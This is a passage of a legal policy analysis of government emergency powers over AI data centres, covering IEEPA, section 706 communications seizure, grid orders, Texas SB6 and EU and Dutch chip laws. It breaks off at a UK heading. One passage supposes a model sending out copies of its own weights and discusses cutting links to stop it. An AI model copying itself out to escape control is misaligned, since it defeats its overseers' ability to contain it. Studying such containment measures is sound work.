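The company could object that the chips and the cloud company are both in America. The government would reply that the danger comes from whoever will control the finished model. It would probably also argue that courts cannot review the declaration. It made that argument in the tariff case, but the justices did not settle the point. If the declaration is valid, the President could choose among several actions.

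| Action | What he would need besides the emergency | The company's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make the cloud company report on the customer and the run | A link between the rental and the declared threat | None that is likely to succeed |
| Suspend the rental temporarily | An investigation under way | The investigation is a pretext or has gone on too long |
| Ban the rental and cancel the contract | A finding that the rental contributes to the declared threat | The ban indirectly restricts the export of information |
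| Block payments to the cloud company | A foreign interest in the payments, which is plain here | The payments have nothing to do with the declared threat |
| Freeze the data and weights stored in Texas | A foreign interest in them, which is also plain | Finished weights are informational materials |
| Take ownership of the weights | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack, and a finding that the company took part or helped | It had no part in either |

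To keep the customer from moving its model abroad, officials would have to freeze the stored weights at the same moment as they stopped the training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if the President banned the rental on day 20 but gave the customer a few days to leave, it could download its latest copy and continue in another country. The cloud company would have little reason to resist, because the Act would protect it from a lawsuit by its customer, and it could face a civil penalty of up to $288 million if it ignored the order and completed the $144 million rental.

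The government would not get any computing capacity. The Singapore company's only interest in the chips is its contract, so once the President cancelled the contract, the chips would be purely American property and IEEPA would no longer apply to them. The cloud company could then rent them to an American developer. If the Defense Department wanted them, it would have to rent them like any other customer or place a rated order under the DPA.

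## Communications seizure and internet shutdown powers

Customers reach a data centre over communications networks, and in wartime the President has clear statutory power over those networks. He can order a company to close its lines or authorise a federal department to use them. The power goes back to the First World War, when President Wilson's government took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems seven months after it took over the railways.

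### The telephone takeover of 1918–19

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephones for years. In June 1918 he told Congress that private control left military messages open to spies. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the only witnesses at the House hearing were Burleson and two other officials known to favour a permanent takeover. Wilson promised to use the takeover power only if telegraph workers went on strike, and the House passed the measure by 222 votes to 4.

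The joint resolution of 16 July 1918 let the President take control of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system whenever he thought national security or defence required it. He had to pay just compensation, and he had to give up control once the peace treaty was ratified. Six days later, without waiting for a strike, Wilson proclaimed that the government would take over the telephone and telegraph lines at the end of the month.

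The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told managers and operators to carry on as before. From January 1919, a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. The contract with AT&T, the dominant telephone company, maintained its dividend of $8 a share and left the government with the operating risks. But when the Commercial Cable Company refused to let Burleson run the competing transatlantic cables as one system, he removed its officers, directors and owners from control.

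He also approved 34 mergers between competing telephone businesses, and Janson and Yoo argue that his policy helped AT&T regain its monopoly. A government that ran AI data centres for a year could likewise affect which companies dominate the market long after it returned the buildings.

Customers had expected lower prices from an owner that did not need a profit, but Burleson introduced an installation charge of up to $15 and raised long-distance rates by 20%. These changes and later increases in local rates cost customers about $50 million. Inflation explains much of the increase, since consumer prices were rising by about 17% a year, or roughly 37% between mid-1917 and mid-1919, according to purple motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*. But the same account concludes that telephone rates rose faster than they would have under the state regulators.

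Service seems to have got worse, which a Post Office official blamed on the thousands of telephone workers who had joined the army. Operators in New England went on strike in April 1919. The system lost money, and the Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million. By June the companies, the state regulators and a union representative were asking Congress to end federal control, and the government returned the lines at midnight on 31 July 1919.

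South Dakota had meanwhile sued to stop the new rates for calls within the state, arguing, among other things, that the fighting was over before Burleson ordered them. Eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the government in *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). They held that Congress could authorise the takeover under its war powers, and that the resolution allowed complete control, including control of local rates. They also held that whether conditions had justified the takeover was "beyond the reach of judicial power". A President who seized a network today would rely heavily on this case. It is much more helpful to him than *Youngstown*, because Congress had authorised Wilson's seizure but not Truman's.

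### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Wilson's authority ended with the war. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave the President emergency powers over radio stations, and Congress extended them to wire communication in January 1942. These powers are in section 706 of the Act, which appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code as section 606. Congress last changed their substance in 1951.

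| Subsection | What must exist first | What the President may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | A war in which the US is engaged | Make carriers put essential defence communications first | The end of the war |
| (c) Radio | A proclamation of war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend FCC rules, close stations and remove their equipment, or let a federal department use them | None stated |
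| (d) Wire | A proclamation of war, or a threat of war, involving the US | The same, for wire facilities | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress so resolve |

The other subsections support these three. Subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force during a war. Subsection (f) preserves most state taxes and police regulations, and (g) stops the President from changing FCC rules in ways the FCC could not. Under subsection (h), a company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

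The difference between the radio and wire triggers would matter in an AI emergency. After an earthquake, the President could close mobile phone masts under subsection (c) but could not close a fibre-optic cable under subsection (d) without proclaiming a threat of war. A cyberattack by a hostile state might well justify that proclamation. It would be much harder to justify if an American company lost control of its own model, because it would be unclear who was threatening war.

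The Act does not define "war" or "threat of war", and the regulations in the eCFR define a "wartime emergency" only as a crisis that permits the President to use section 706. In *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the communications researcher Matthew Conaty warns that the few relevant court decisions are old and "enormously deferential" to the President. That fairly describes *Dakota Central*, but the US was at war when Wilson acted. A court might be less willing to accept a threat of war that was not evident outside the White House.

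Under subsection (e), as under the DPA's expired requisition title, an owner who rejects the compensation the President sets receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. But the section requires payment only when the government uses or controls a facility, not when the President merely closes it. The owner of a closed facility could still claim a taking under the Fifth Amendment, though the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1958 from owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War. Section 706 also protects carriers from liability when they give priority to defence messages, but it doesn't protect a company that obeys an order to close.

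Presidents have rarely used the section. President Roosevelt used it three days after Pearl Harbor to issue an order on radio stations and priority communications, and the order stayed in force until 1947. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, wrongly asserts that no President has ever used the section. No President appears to have closed a private wire network under subsection (d).

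### Whether a data centre is a wire facility

Subsection (d) covers "any facility or station for wire communication". If a data centre fits that phrase, the President could close it, remove its racks of accelerators or hand them to the Defense Department during a war or a proclaimed threat of war. This would give him a clear power to seize computing capacity, which the surviving plant-seizure laws do not quite provide.

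The government's best argument comes from the Act's definition of wire communication. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines it as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes all facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", among them the receipt and forwarding of messages. Every large data centre has routers and fibre-optic links that do this. A regulation in the eCFR defines a station as "transmitting or receiving equipment", which would also describe these routers and links.

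A lawyer could make the bolder argument that the cluster itself is a communications facility, because thousands of chips constantly exchange signals over cables inside the building during training. But an office printer also transmits signals by wire, and a judge would be suspicious of a reading that turned every networked building in the country into a communications facility. The major questions doctrine would give the owner another argument against it.

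The owner would reply that computing is not communication, because the definition covers transmission "between the points of origin and reception" and an AI model sits at one of those points. The network carries a user's question to the data centre and the chatbot's answer back, but the accelerators compute the answer. The owner would argue that they are therefore not "incidental" to the transmission.

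Congress drew a similar line in 1996, when it separated "telecommunications services", which carry a customer's information unchanged, from "information services", which store, process or generate information. A commissioner's statement published by the FCC (2024) describes telecommunications services as heavily regulated and information services as lightly regulated. Cloud computing looks much like an information service. In January 2025 a federal appeals court classified even broadband internet access as an information service when it struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which would have required internet providers to treat traffic equally.

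That ruling probably weakens the President's power under subsection (a), which applies only to a "carrier". It matters less for subsection (d), which does not mention carriers or telecommunications services, because an information service can still travel over a wire facility. Before the ruling, the legal scholar David Opderbeck had warned supporters of net neutrality, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, that giving the FCC more authority over the internet might also give the President more emergency power over it.

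The owner has the better argument about the accelerators, but the government has the better one about the routers and cables. A court could therefore sensibly let the President close the building's outside links but not take its chips. That distinction would be harder to apply to sites that mainly connect different companies' networks and rent out only a little computing space.

The radio power is easier to trigger, but it would not get around the problem. Computer chips emit some electromagnetic radiation, but subsection (c) lets the President close a device for that reason only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which a rack of accelerators is not.

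Using communications law to regulate AI models would be harder still. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject both the Communications Act and IEEPA as a basis for compulsory government testing of new models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asked the FCC to consider whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws* calls the legal options for overriding those laws "shaky at best".

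### The internet "kill switch"

People began to use the phrase "kill switch" for the internet during a debate over cybersecurity, and a later bill on AI borrowed it. A 2009 Senate bill would have let the President order a shutdown in a cyber emergency. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced another bill with broad emergency powers, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. When critics objected, the sponsors replied that section 706 already let the President shut down a network, and that their bill would in practice limit him.

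According to Opderbeck, the Senate committee agreed in its report on the bill that the President could close a network, but doubted that he could order a milder step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code. It would be odd if the law allowed only the most drastic response. An older Justice Department opinion on the radio power advised that the President could control a station just enough to stop particular messages. In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court also saw "some ground" for thinking that Wilson could have taken less than the whole telephone system. These sources make the committee's doubt less convincing, though neither interpreted subsection (d).

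The committee also doubted that section 706 reached companies outside the communications sector, such as electricity generators. A cloud company would likewise argue that the section does not reach its accelerators.

In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Most of the country went offline within about an hour and stayed offline for five days. Officials had to instruct only a few companies, because a few large providers carried nearly all of Egypt's traffic. An American President would have to deal with thousands of separately run networks. The following month, Lieberman and his colleagues revised their bill to state that it gave nobody authority to shut down the internet, but Congress never passed it.

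President Obama's Executive Order 13618, of July 2012, reorganised emergency communications planning. It told the Department of Homeland Security to meet priority needs using privately owned networks "when appropriate". Some critics read this instruction as permission for a takeover, which revived the earlier fear. The order could not give the government any power that Congress had not already granted. It delegated most of the section 706 powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the director could use them only after the President had personally made the proclamations and findings that the section requires.

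Standard Operating Procedure 303 is a more practical shutdown plan. The government and mobile phone companies agreed on it in 2006, after the 2005 London bombings, to cut off mobile service in areas where someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and won in district court in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court decided that the government could withhold material whose release might endanger lives, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The lawsuit was about secrecy, so no court decided whether a shutdown under the procedure would be legal.

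In September 2020, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters proposed repealing the closure and takeover powers. Their bill, the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (U.S. Senate, 2020), would have struck out subsections (c) to (g) and kept the wartime priority power. It died in committee at the end of the year, according to BillTrack50 (2020).

Representative Anna Eshoo preferred to restrict the powers. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* explains that her bill would have required the President to identify an imminent and specific threat to life or national security and use the least restrictive means of addressing it. The bill would also have set a 48-hour limit, which Congress could extend, and required the government to compensate providers and their customers. The compensation requirement would have filled the gap in subsection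 (e) by giving a cloud company's customers a claim they lack today.

Congress does not appear to have changed section 706 in 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 Representative Paul Gosar offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have barred the President from spending federal money to use subsections (c) or (d) (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, 2025), but it does not seem to have become law. Conaty said in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025) that he knew of nobody else pressing for reform.

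### What cutting the links would do

Suppose the country is at war and the President orders a cloud company to close every outside link to one data centre. People using a model hosted there would lose access within seconds, as would every other customer with work in the building, perhaps including hospitals and banks. If the developer also ran the model elsewhere, it could redirect its users there, and they might notice only a slower service.

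A training run could continue in a data center cut off from outside networks if the training data and software are stored on site, because the chips exchange data over the building's internal network. The developer's engineers could no longer monitor the run or repair faults remotely, so a serious failure might stop it until someone reached the building. But staff on site could restart it from a saved copy, and a well-prepared developer would send more engineers.

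Disconnection would immediately stop some training runs, because they are spread over several data centres, draw their data from remote storage, or train a model by having it use websites and outside software. The government would need to know how a developer had set up its run to predict the effect of disconnecting it.

Disconnection would be more useful for keeping a model from getting out. If officials feared that spies were copying the weights, or that the model was sending out copies of itself, closing the links would stop the transfer. Someone could still carry the weights out on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

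## Emergency control of data centres' electricity

Cutting off a data centre's electricity stops its chips unless the site can generate its own, while cutting its outside links can leave them running. The US Energy Secretary has broad emergency powers over the grid, and in 2026 he repeatedly let grid operators order data centres to switch to their backup generators. Texas went further by requiring large new electricity users to accept that their utility can cut their power in a grid emergency.

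### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

Congress passed section 202(c) in 1935. The Energy Secretary can use it in wartime, or whenever he determines that there is an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The President does not have to declare an emergency first, though President Trump did declare a national energy emergency in January 2025.

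The Secretary can order whatever temporary connections between facilities, and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", he thinks will best meet the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), this power covers almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

The section sets no general time limit. An order that might make a power plant break environmental rules can last up to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for as long as he thinks the emergency requires. A 2023 order in Texas ran for four hours on each of two days, while a series of orders in Virginia kept two coal-fired units available from June 2017 to March 2019. A House bill, H.R. 7977, would apply the 90-day limit to every order.

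A federal appeals court narrowed the power in September 2026, when it struck down an order that had delayed the closure of a coal plant in Michigan. It held that the section covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". The practice has continued since the ruling. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists a new order in November for J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant.

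It is uncertain whether the Secretary could use the section to cut off a data centre. The text lets him require electricity delivery but does not expressly let him forbid it. Between 2000 and 2024, every order either required certain generators to run or connected the main Texas grid to its neighbours. The government could argue that during a shortage, an order to supply homes and hospitals first necessarily means less for everyone else. That argument seems reasonable when the grid is short of power. If the grid had plenty of power and officials only wanted to halt a training run, the September ruling would make the order very hard to defend.

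### The October 2026 order

Many data centres have diesel generators and batteries that normally sit idle. In January 2026 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators across the country, offering to issue emergency orders that would put this equipment to use. He said he would issue them only if the grid's own generators could not meet demand, and only for backup equipment at noncritical sites. His department estimates that the country has more than 35,000 megawatts of unused backup generation.

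PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It asked for an order on 11 October 2026. The weather was warm but not extreme, and PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) forecast peak demand of about 113,000 megawatts, two thirds of July's record. But a third of PJM's generating capacity was out of service, mostly for planned maintenance.

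Wright issued Order No. 202-26-50 the next day, and it was in force from 13 to 16 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), the order required PJM to run specified power plants as needed. It also allowed PJM to direct backup generators to operate as a last resort, just before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3. At this level, the highest of three, a grid operator may have to cut off ordinary customers to prevent a wider failure. PJM could call on local distribution companies to help carry out the order, but PJM held the authority to direct the generators.

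An earlier order for the same region, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), shows what such a direction demands of a data centre. Issued in July, it used the same last-resort trigger:

- Once PJM gave the direction, the site's owner had to run its backup generators or batteries, even if they had no connection to the grid.
- When the emergency ended, the owner could shut them down gradually.
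- PJM had to send the department a list of the equipment within a day.
- The order exempted backup equipment that served a critical need, such as generators at hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and water plants.

The July order did not require anyone to stop computing, so a data centre with enough backup power could have carried on as normal. The exemption might also have caused disputes. A cloud company could argue that its generators serve a critical need because hospitals run their software in its building, but the order's examples are all places that provide the critical service themselves.

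David Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, writes in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026) that the October order was the ninth of its kind that year and that PJM had not used its power over backup generators under any of them. It came close on the evening of 2 July. In October it managed by calling power plants back from maintenance, recalling some exports and paying customers to use less. The orders' provisions on power plants were more useful, and PJM (2026) reports that some plants ran beyond their normal limits under them in September.

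The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that, outside PJM, backup generation ran in Florida in February under emergency orders, but it is unclear whether any of it belonged to data centres.

PJM has about 11,000 megawatts of data-centre demand. If all of it had switched to backup power on 13 October, demand on the grid would have fallen by about a tenth. The real reduction would have been smaller, since some sites lack enough generators and others would have been exempt.

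PJM also wanted a permanent way to curtail large users that had not supplied new generating capacity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets, rejected most of the plan in October. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission thought the curtailment plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. A state legislature can impose such a rule without raising the first objection.

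### Texas Senate Bill 6

In June 2025, Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which provides for emergency control of electricity at sites with a demand of at least 75 megawatts. The state's Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 75 megawatts can power roughly 54,000 H100s. A frontier training cluster would therefore easily exceed the threshold.

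The law gives ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, three ways to reduce a large site's demand:

1. Before an expected emergency, ERCOT can call on large users that have agreed to cut their demand in return for payment. They get at least a day's notice.
2. If the emergency worsens and the market has nothing more to offer, ERCOT can have the local utility tell a large site to start its backup generators or use less power. This applies to sites whose backup can cover at least half their demand.
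3. If ERCOT has to order blackouts to save the grid, the utility can cut the site's supply itself. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must have the necessary equipment or procedures in place first.

The last of these gives a utility direct control over a data centre's computing without the owner's cooperation. But the utility can use it only in a grid emergency, and the requirement does not cover sites that connected before 2026. A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by building several smaller sites, though this would slow training somewhat.

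Federal orders can apply in Texas too. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, Wright let ERCOT direct data centres to run their backup generators.

### Shedding load at a 500-megawatt site

Suppose a new data centre in Texas uses 500 megawatts. During a winter storm, ERCOT orders blackouts and the utility cuts off the site's entire grid supply for six hours. The site has 150 megawatts of diesel generation, plus batteries that supply power for the few minutes the generators take to start. The owner uses this power to keep its inference service running and protect its stored data.

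| Use | Normal demand (megawatts) | During the cut (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 | 100 |
| Storage and other shared equipment | 50 | 50 |
| Training on 250,000 H100s | 350 | 0 |
| **Total** | **500** | **150** |

Customers using the finished model might notice nothing. At a typical 270 litres per megawatt-hour, the generators would burn about 243,000 litres of diesel over the six hours, or about seven road tankers' worth. Covering the whole site would take 810,000 litres and more than three times as many generators. A developer may reasonably decide that backup power for training is too expensive, because training can stop and start again.

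A training run that loses power restarts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model weights, the training program's other working numbers and its place in the data. The checkpoint is kept in storage, so it survives when the accelerators lose power. If the developer saves one every 30 minutes, a sudden cut destroys at most half an hour of training. With ten minutes' warning, the developer could probably save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

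The larger loss is the time the machines spend idle. The figures below are based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour, an hour to restart the cluster, and the worst case for the checkpoint.

| Loss | Hours | GPU-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training since the last checkpoint | 0.5 | 125,000 | $250,000 |
| Power cut | 6 | 1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Restart | 1 | 250,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **1,875,000** | **$3,750,000** |

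This delays a 90-day training run by about 0.35%. Restarting could take longer if the sudden loss of power damaged equipment, and weekly cuts would put a site much further behind.

If the power stayed off for 90 days, the developer would lose 540 million GPU-hours, worth more than $1 billion. It could copy the checkpoint to another data centre and continue there, but it would have to find 250,000 free accelerators or train more slowly on fewer.

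A site with its own full-size gas plant could keep training throughout. But the Energy Secretary could try to make the plant supply the grid instead, because section 202(c) covers generation and delivery. The plant would need a suitable grid connection. Its owner could seek payment for the electricity but would have a much weaker claim for the lost training time.

### Priority for energy and grid equipment

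The government can also use emergency powers to get data centres more electricity. Many new sites are waiting for transformers and other grid equipment, and a DPA priority rating could get this equipment delivered sooner.

In March 2026 President Trump gave the Energy Department direct authority over energy contracts under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Section 101(c) contains a separate power, meant to "maximize domestic energy supplies", which a 2012 executive order had split between two departments. The Energy Secretary decided which goods were critical and essential, and the Commerce Secretary used the power to get them. The March order appears to let the Energy Department do both.

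Section 101(c) fits some equipment better than the rest. A transformer that connects a new power station to the grid helps increase the energy supply, but one inside a data centre helps the site consume energy. The department would probably have to rate the data centre's transformer under section 101(a) instead and link the site to a national defense programme.

On 20 April Trump signed five determinations under Title III, the Act's funding title, covering grid infrastructure, coal, petroleum, natural gas and large energy projects. *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (Northey and Marshall, 2026) reports that the grid determination includes transformers, substations, high-voltage components and the equipment used to make them. The determination lets the Energy Department spend money on these goods but does not give anyone's orders priority.

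A White House official said the department needed the determinations to spend money that Congress approved in a 2025 law. The Federation of American Scientists identifies $1 billion of DPA funding in that law, but says the government may already have committed some of it. Congress separately gave the department $375 million for transformers and other grid components. The federation thinks the department could use this money to plan DPA projects but probably not to pay for them.

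Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the determinations an "unprecedented abuse" of the Act to promote fossil fuels. President Biden had also used the Act for transformers in 2022, so the grid determination departs less from precedent than those on coal and petroleum. Data centres would benefit from the grid determination only indirectly, and perhaps not for years, because manufacturers first have to build the extra capacity.

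No agency appears to have announced a priority rating for a commercial data centre's equipment. The Defense Department uses ratings routinely, so some equipment for military data centres probably carries one. If the Energy Department began rating transformers for commercial data centres, they could open sooner, but towns and factories that had ordered the same equipment would have to wait longer.

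## Emergency powers over compute outside the United States

Slightly more than half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. Other governments have emergency powers over the rest, but they created those powers for chip shortages, floods and wars, not for AI. The European Union's powers are narrow and slow to activate, while British and Chinese law would let officials take over a data centre outright in a serious enough crisis.

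| Law | Who decides | What triggers it | What officials can order | What they pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act, 2023 | The Council (ministers of the member states), on a proposal from the European Commission | A chip shortage that seriously harms critical sectors | Information, and priority for some chip orders | A fair and reasonable price |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, 2024 | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | A crisis that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains | Information, and priority for goods if the company agrees | A fair price that reflects the company's opportunity costs |
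| Dutch Goods Availability Act, 1952 | One minister | A risk that goods will be unavailable in an emergency | In the one recent case, a freeze on major company decisions | Nothing in that case, because the state bought nothing |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, 2004 | Ministers, with Parliament's approval soon afterwards | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could require | Compensation is optional, subject to human rights law |
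| Chinese National Defense Mobilization Law, 2010 | The national legislature's standing committee, or the government and military leadership if the threat is direct | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Requisition of civilian facilities, equipment and premises | Compensation for damage and direct losses |

### The Chips Act's crisis stage

The European Union passed its Chips Act in September 2023, after a chip shortage had held up car production. Under the Act, a semiconductor crisis exists only when serious disruption causes significant shortages that keep critical sectors, such as health, energy or digital infrastructure, from getting or repairing essential products. Long waits for AI chips would not be enough if hospitals and power grids were still working normally.

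The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis before it can propose the crisis stage. The Council can then activate the stage by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can renew it. The US President can use the Defense Production Act's priority power without any of these steps.

During a crisis, the European Commission can ask any company in the chip supply chain about its production capacity and current disruptions. A company that deliberately or through gross negligence gives a false, incomplete or late answer can be fined up to €300,000.

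The Commission can also issue priority-rated orders, which take precedence over a company's other contracts. It can send them only to plants with a special status under the Act, to companies that agreed to accept such orders in return for public money, and to companies that have received a similar order from a foreign government. The buyer must be in a critical sector, or supply one, and must itself have tried to deal with the shortage.

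The Commission has to hear the company before issuing the order. It must drop the plan in either of two situations:

- The company could not fill the order, for technical reasons or lack of capacity, even if it put the order first.
- The order would impose an unreasonable economic burden and particular hardship, for example by endangering the business.

The hardship ground gives European companies more protection than American suppliers, who must normally keep complying while they seek an exception.

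A European company that defies a valid order can be fined up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €411,000 a day, or more than €8 million over 20 working days. The maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000.

For AI, the Act's main weakness is that Europe has very few suppliers that could usefully receive an order from the Commission. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. A priority-rated order might get power-control chips for a data centre, but not the accelerators. The Act doesn't cover cloud services.

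A blockade that cut off the company that makes roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge chips could arguably meet both parts of the crisis test, according to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission would then have its full powers, but no European factory would be able to make the missing chips.

### Use of the Chips Act and its planned revision

The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage. Lotito's *The European Chips Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that in 2025 EU auditors found the crisis mechanisms "not yet ready for deployment". Six companies were still going through the approval processes that priority-rated orders depend on. In June 2026 a Commission impact assessment, published by the Council of the EU, still described officials as "jointly building" the crisis response mechanism.

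That month the Commission proposed a new Chips Act to replace the first. It would keep the definition of a crisis and the Council's role almost unchanged, according to Freshfields, but it would make three changes that matter here:

- **Earlier questions.** The Commission could demand answers once it had received a warning of serious disruption, before the Council declared a crisis. At present companies answer voluntarily at that stage.
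- **More suppliers.** Priority-rated orders could reach approved makers of equipment and materials, chip packagers and some designers, as well as chip factories.
- **A shared data platform.** Companies would pool supply chain data on an industry-run system. Some subsidised or specially approved plants would have to join, and members would not have to answer separate information requests.

The second change could eventually help with AI hardware, because packaging is a bottleneck for accelerators. But the Commission does not expect even pilot production at its planned advanced chip factory before 2030. Ministers debated the proposal in September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026), and the Parliament and the Council can still change it. The Commission also plans to publish a crisis manual by mid-2027 that sets out who does what.

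### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

A second EU law, which covers many other goods and services, has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*. The Council can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months at a time and list the goods and services needed to deal with the crisis.

The European Union excluded semiconductors from this Act because the Chips Act covers them. It did not expressly exclude finished servers or cloud computing, so the Council could probably list both. The Commission could then ask a manufacturer to supply servers to a hospital network first. It could not make such a request to a cloud company for computing time, because priority-rated requests apply only to goods.

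The Commission must also tell the manufacturer explicitly that it is free to refuse the request, which becomes binding only if the manufacturer accepts it. If the manufacturer accepts and then deliberately fails to deliver, the fine is at most €100,000. The Commission's powers to request information are limited too, since a company can decline to answer if answering might significantly disrupt its operations.

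A manufacturer might accept anyway because the price must reflect what it gives up by displacing another customer. Accepting also protects it from that customer's claim for breach of contract, but only if an EU member state's law governs the contract. A server maker whose sales contracts use New York or English law would not have this protection, so refusing would be sensible.

The Act's limits on national governments may prove more useful than its powers over companies. During an emergency, the Act prohibits member states from banning exports of listed goods or services to the rest of the EU. If cloud computing were on the list, France could not reserve French data centres for French users, though it might still cite national security, which the Act leaves to each country.

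The Act is too new to have a track record. Its advisory board scheduled its first formal meeting for 4 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force* (2026). The Council does not appear to have activated the emergency mode since then.

### The Nexperia case

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law from 1952, against the chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that this was the first time the minister had used the Act.

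The Dutch order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or the supply chain. Ordinary production could continue. *When the chips are down*, from the European think tank ECFR, describes the government as having taken ownership of the company, but the order left the shares with Wingtech.

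Karremans acted because he believed Nexperia had serious management failures, including improper transfers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). Sources told the Reuters reporter Foo that the government feared the chief executive was dismantling the European operations and moving production to China. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, separately suspended the chief executive and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

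China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's products from China. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its output to China for packaging and testing, so carmakers in other countries began to run short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

The company then split in practice. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its plant in Guangdong, and the Chinese unit told its employees to follow local managers instead of those in Nijmegen. The Dutch side had most of the wafers and the Chinese side most of the packaging capacity. Although the minister's order could control decisions in Nijmegen, it could not force the Guangdong plant to ship chips.

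In November China let some exports resume, and the European Commission said the "worst-case scenario" had been avoided (Bermingham, *EU says ‘worst-case scenario avoided’*). Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this "a constructive step" (Evertiq, *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China*, 2025). The Dutch government described China's measures on chip supply as a show of goodwill (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

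The company remained divided after the suspension. Nexperia insisted in response that its wafer supply was secure but acknowledged governance problems in China, according to Braun's *State Intervention Paused*. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia and upheld its earlier measures. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) adds that carmakers had by then found ways around the shortage. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that the minister's order could last no more than a year, so it would have expired by 30 September 2026 in any case.

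The order may have kept technology and machinery in Europe, but the dispute it started caused the kind of shortage it was meant to prevent. It is hard to separate the effects of minister Karremans's order from those of the court's measures, because the two came within days of each other. The court's measures have also lasted longer, so he gave up less by suspending his order than it seemed from the headlines.

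A Dutch minister could try the same approach with a foreign-owned cloud company that planned to ship its servers out of the country. Servers are goods, and a freeze on the company's assets would keep them in place. The freeze would not give the government computing time, which is a service and harder to cover under a law about goods. The owner's government could also retaliate, and most European data centres depend on imported chips and spare parts.

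### The United Kingdom

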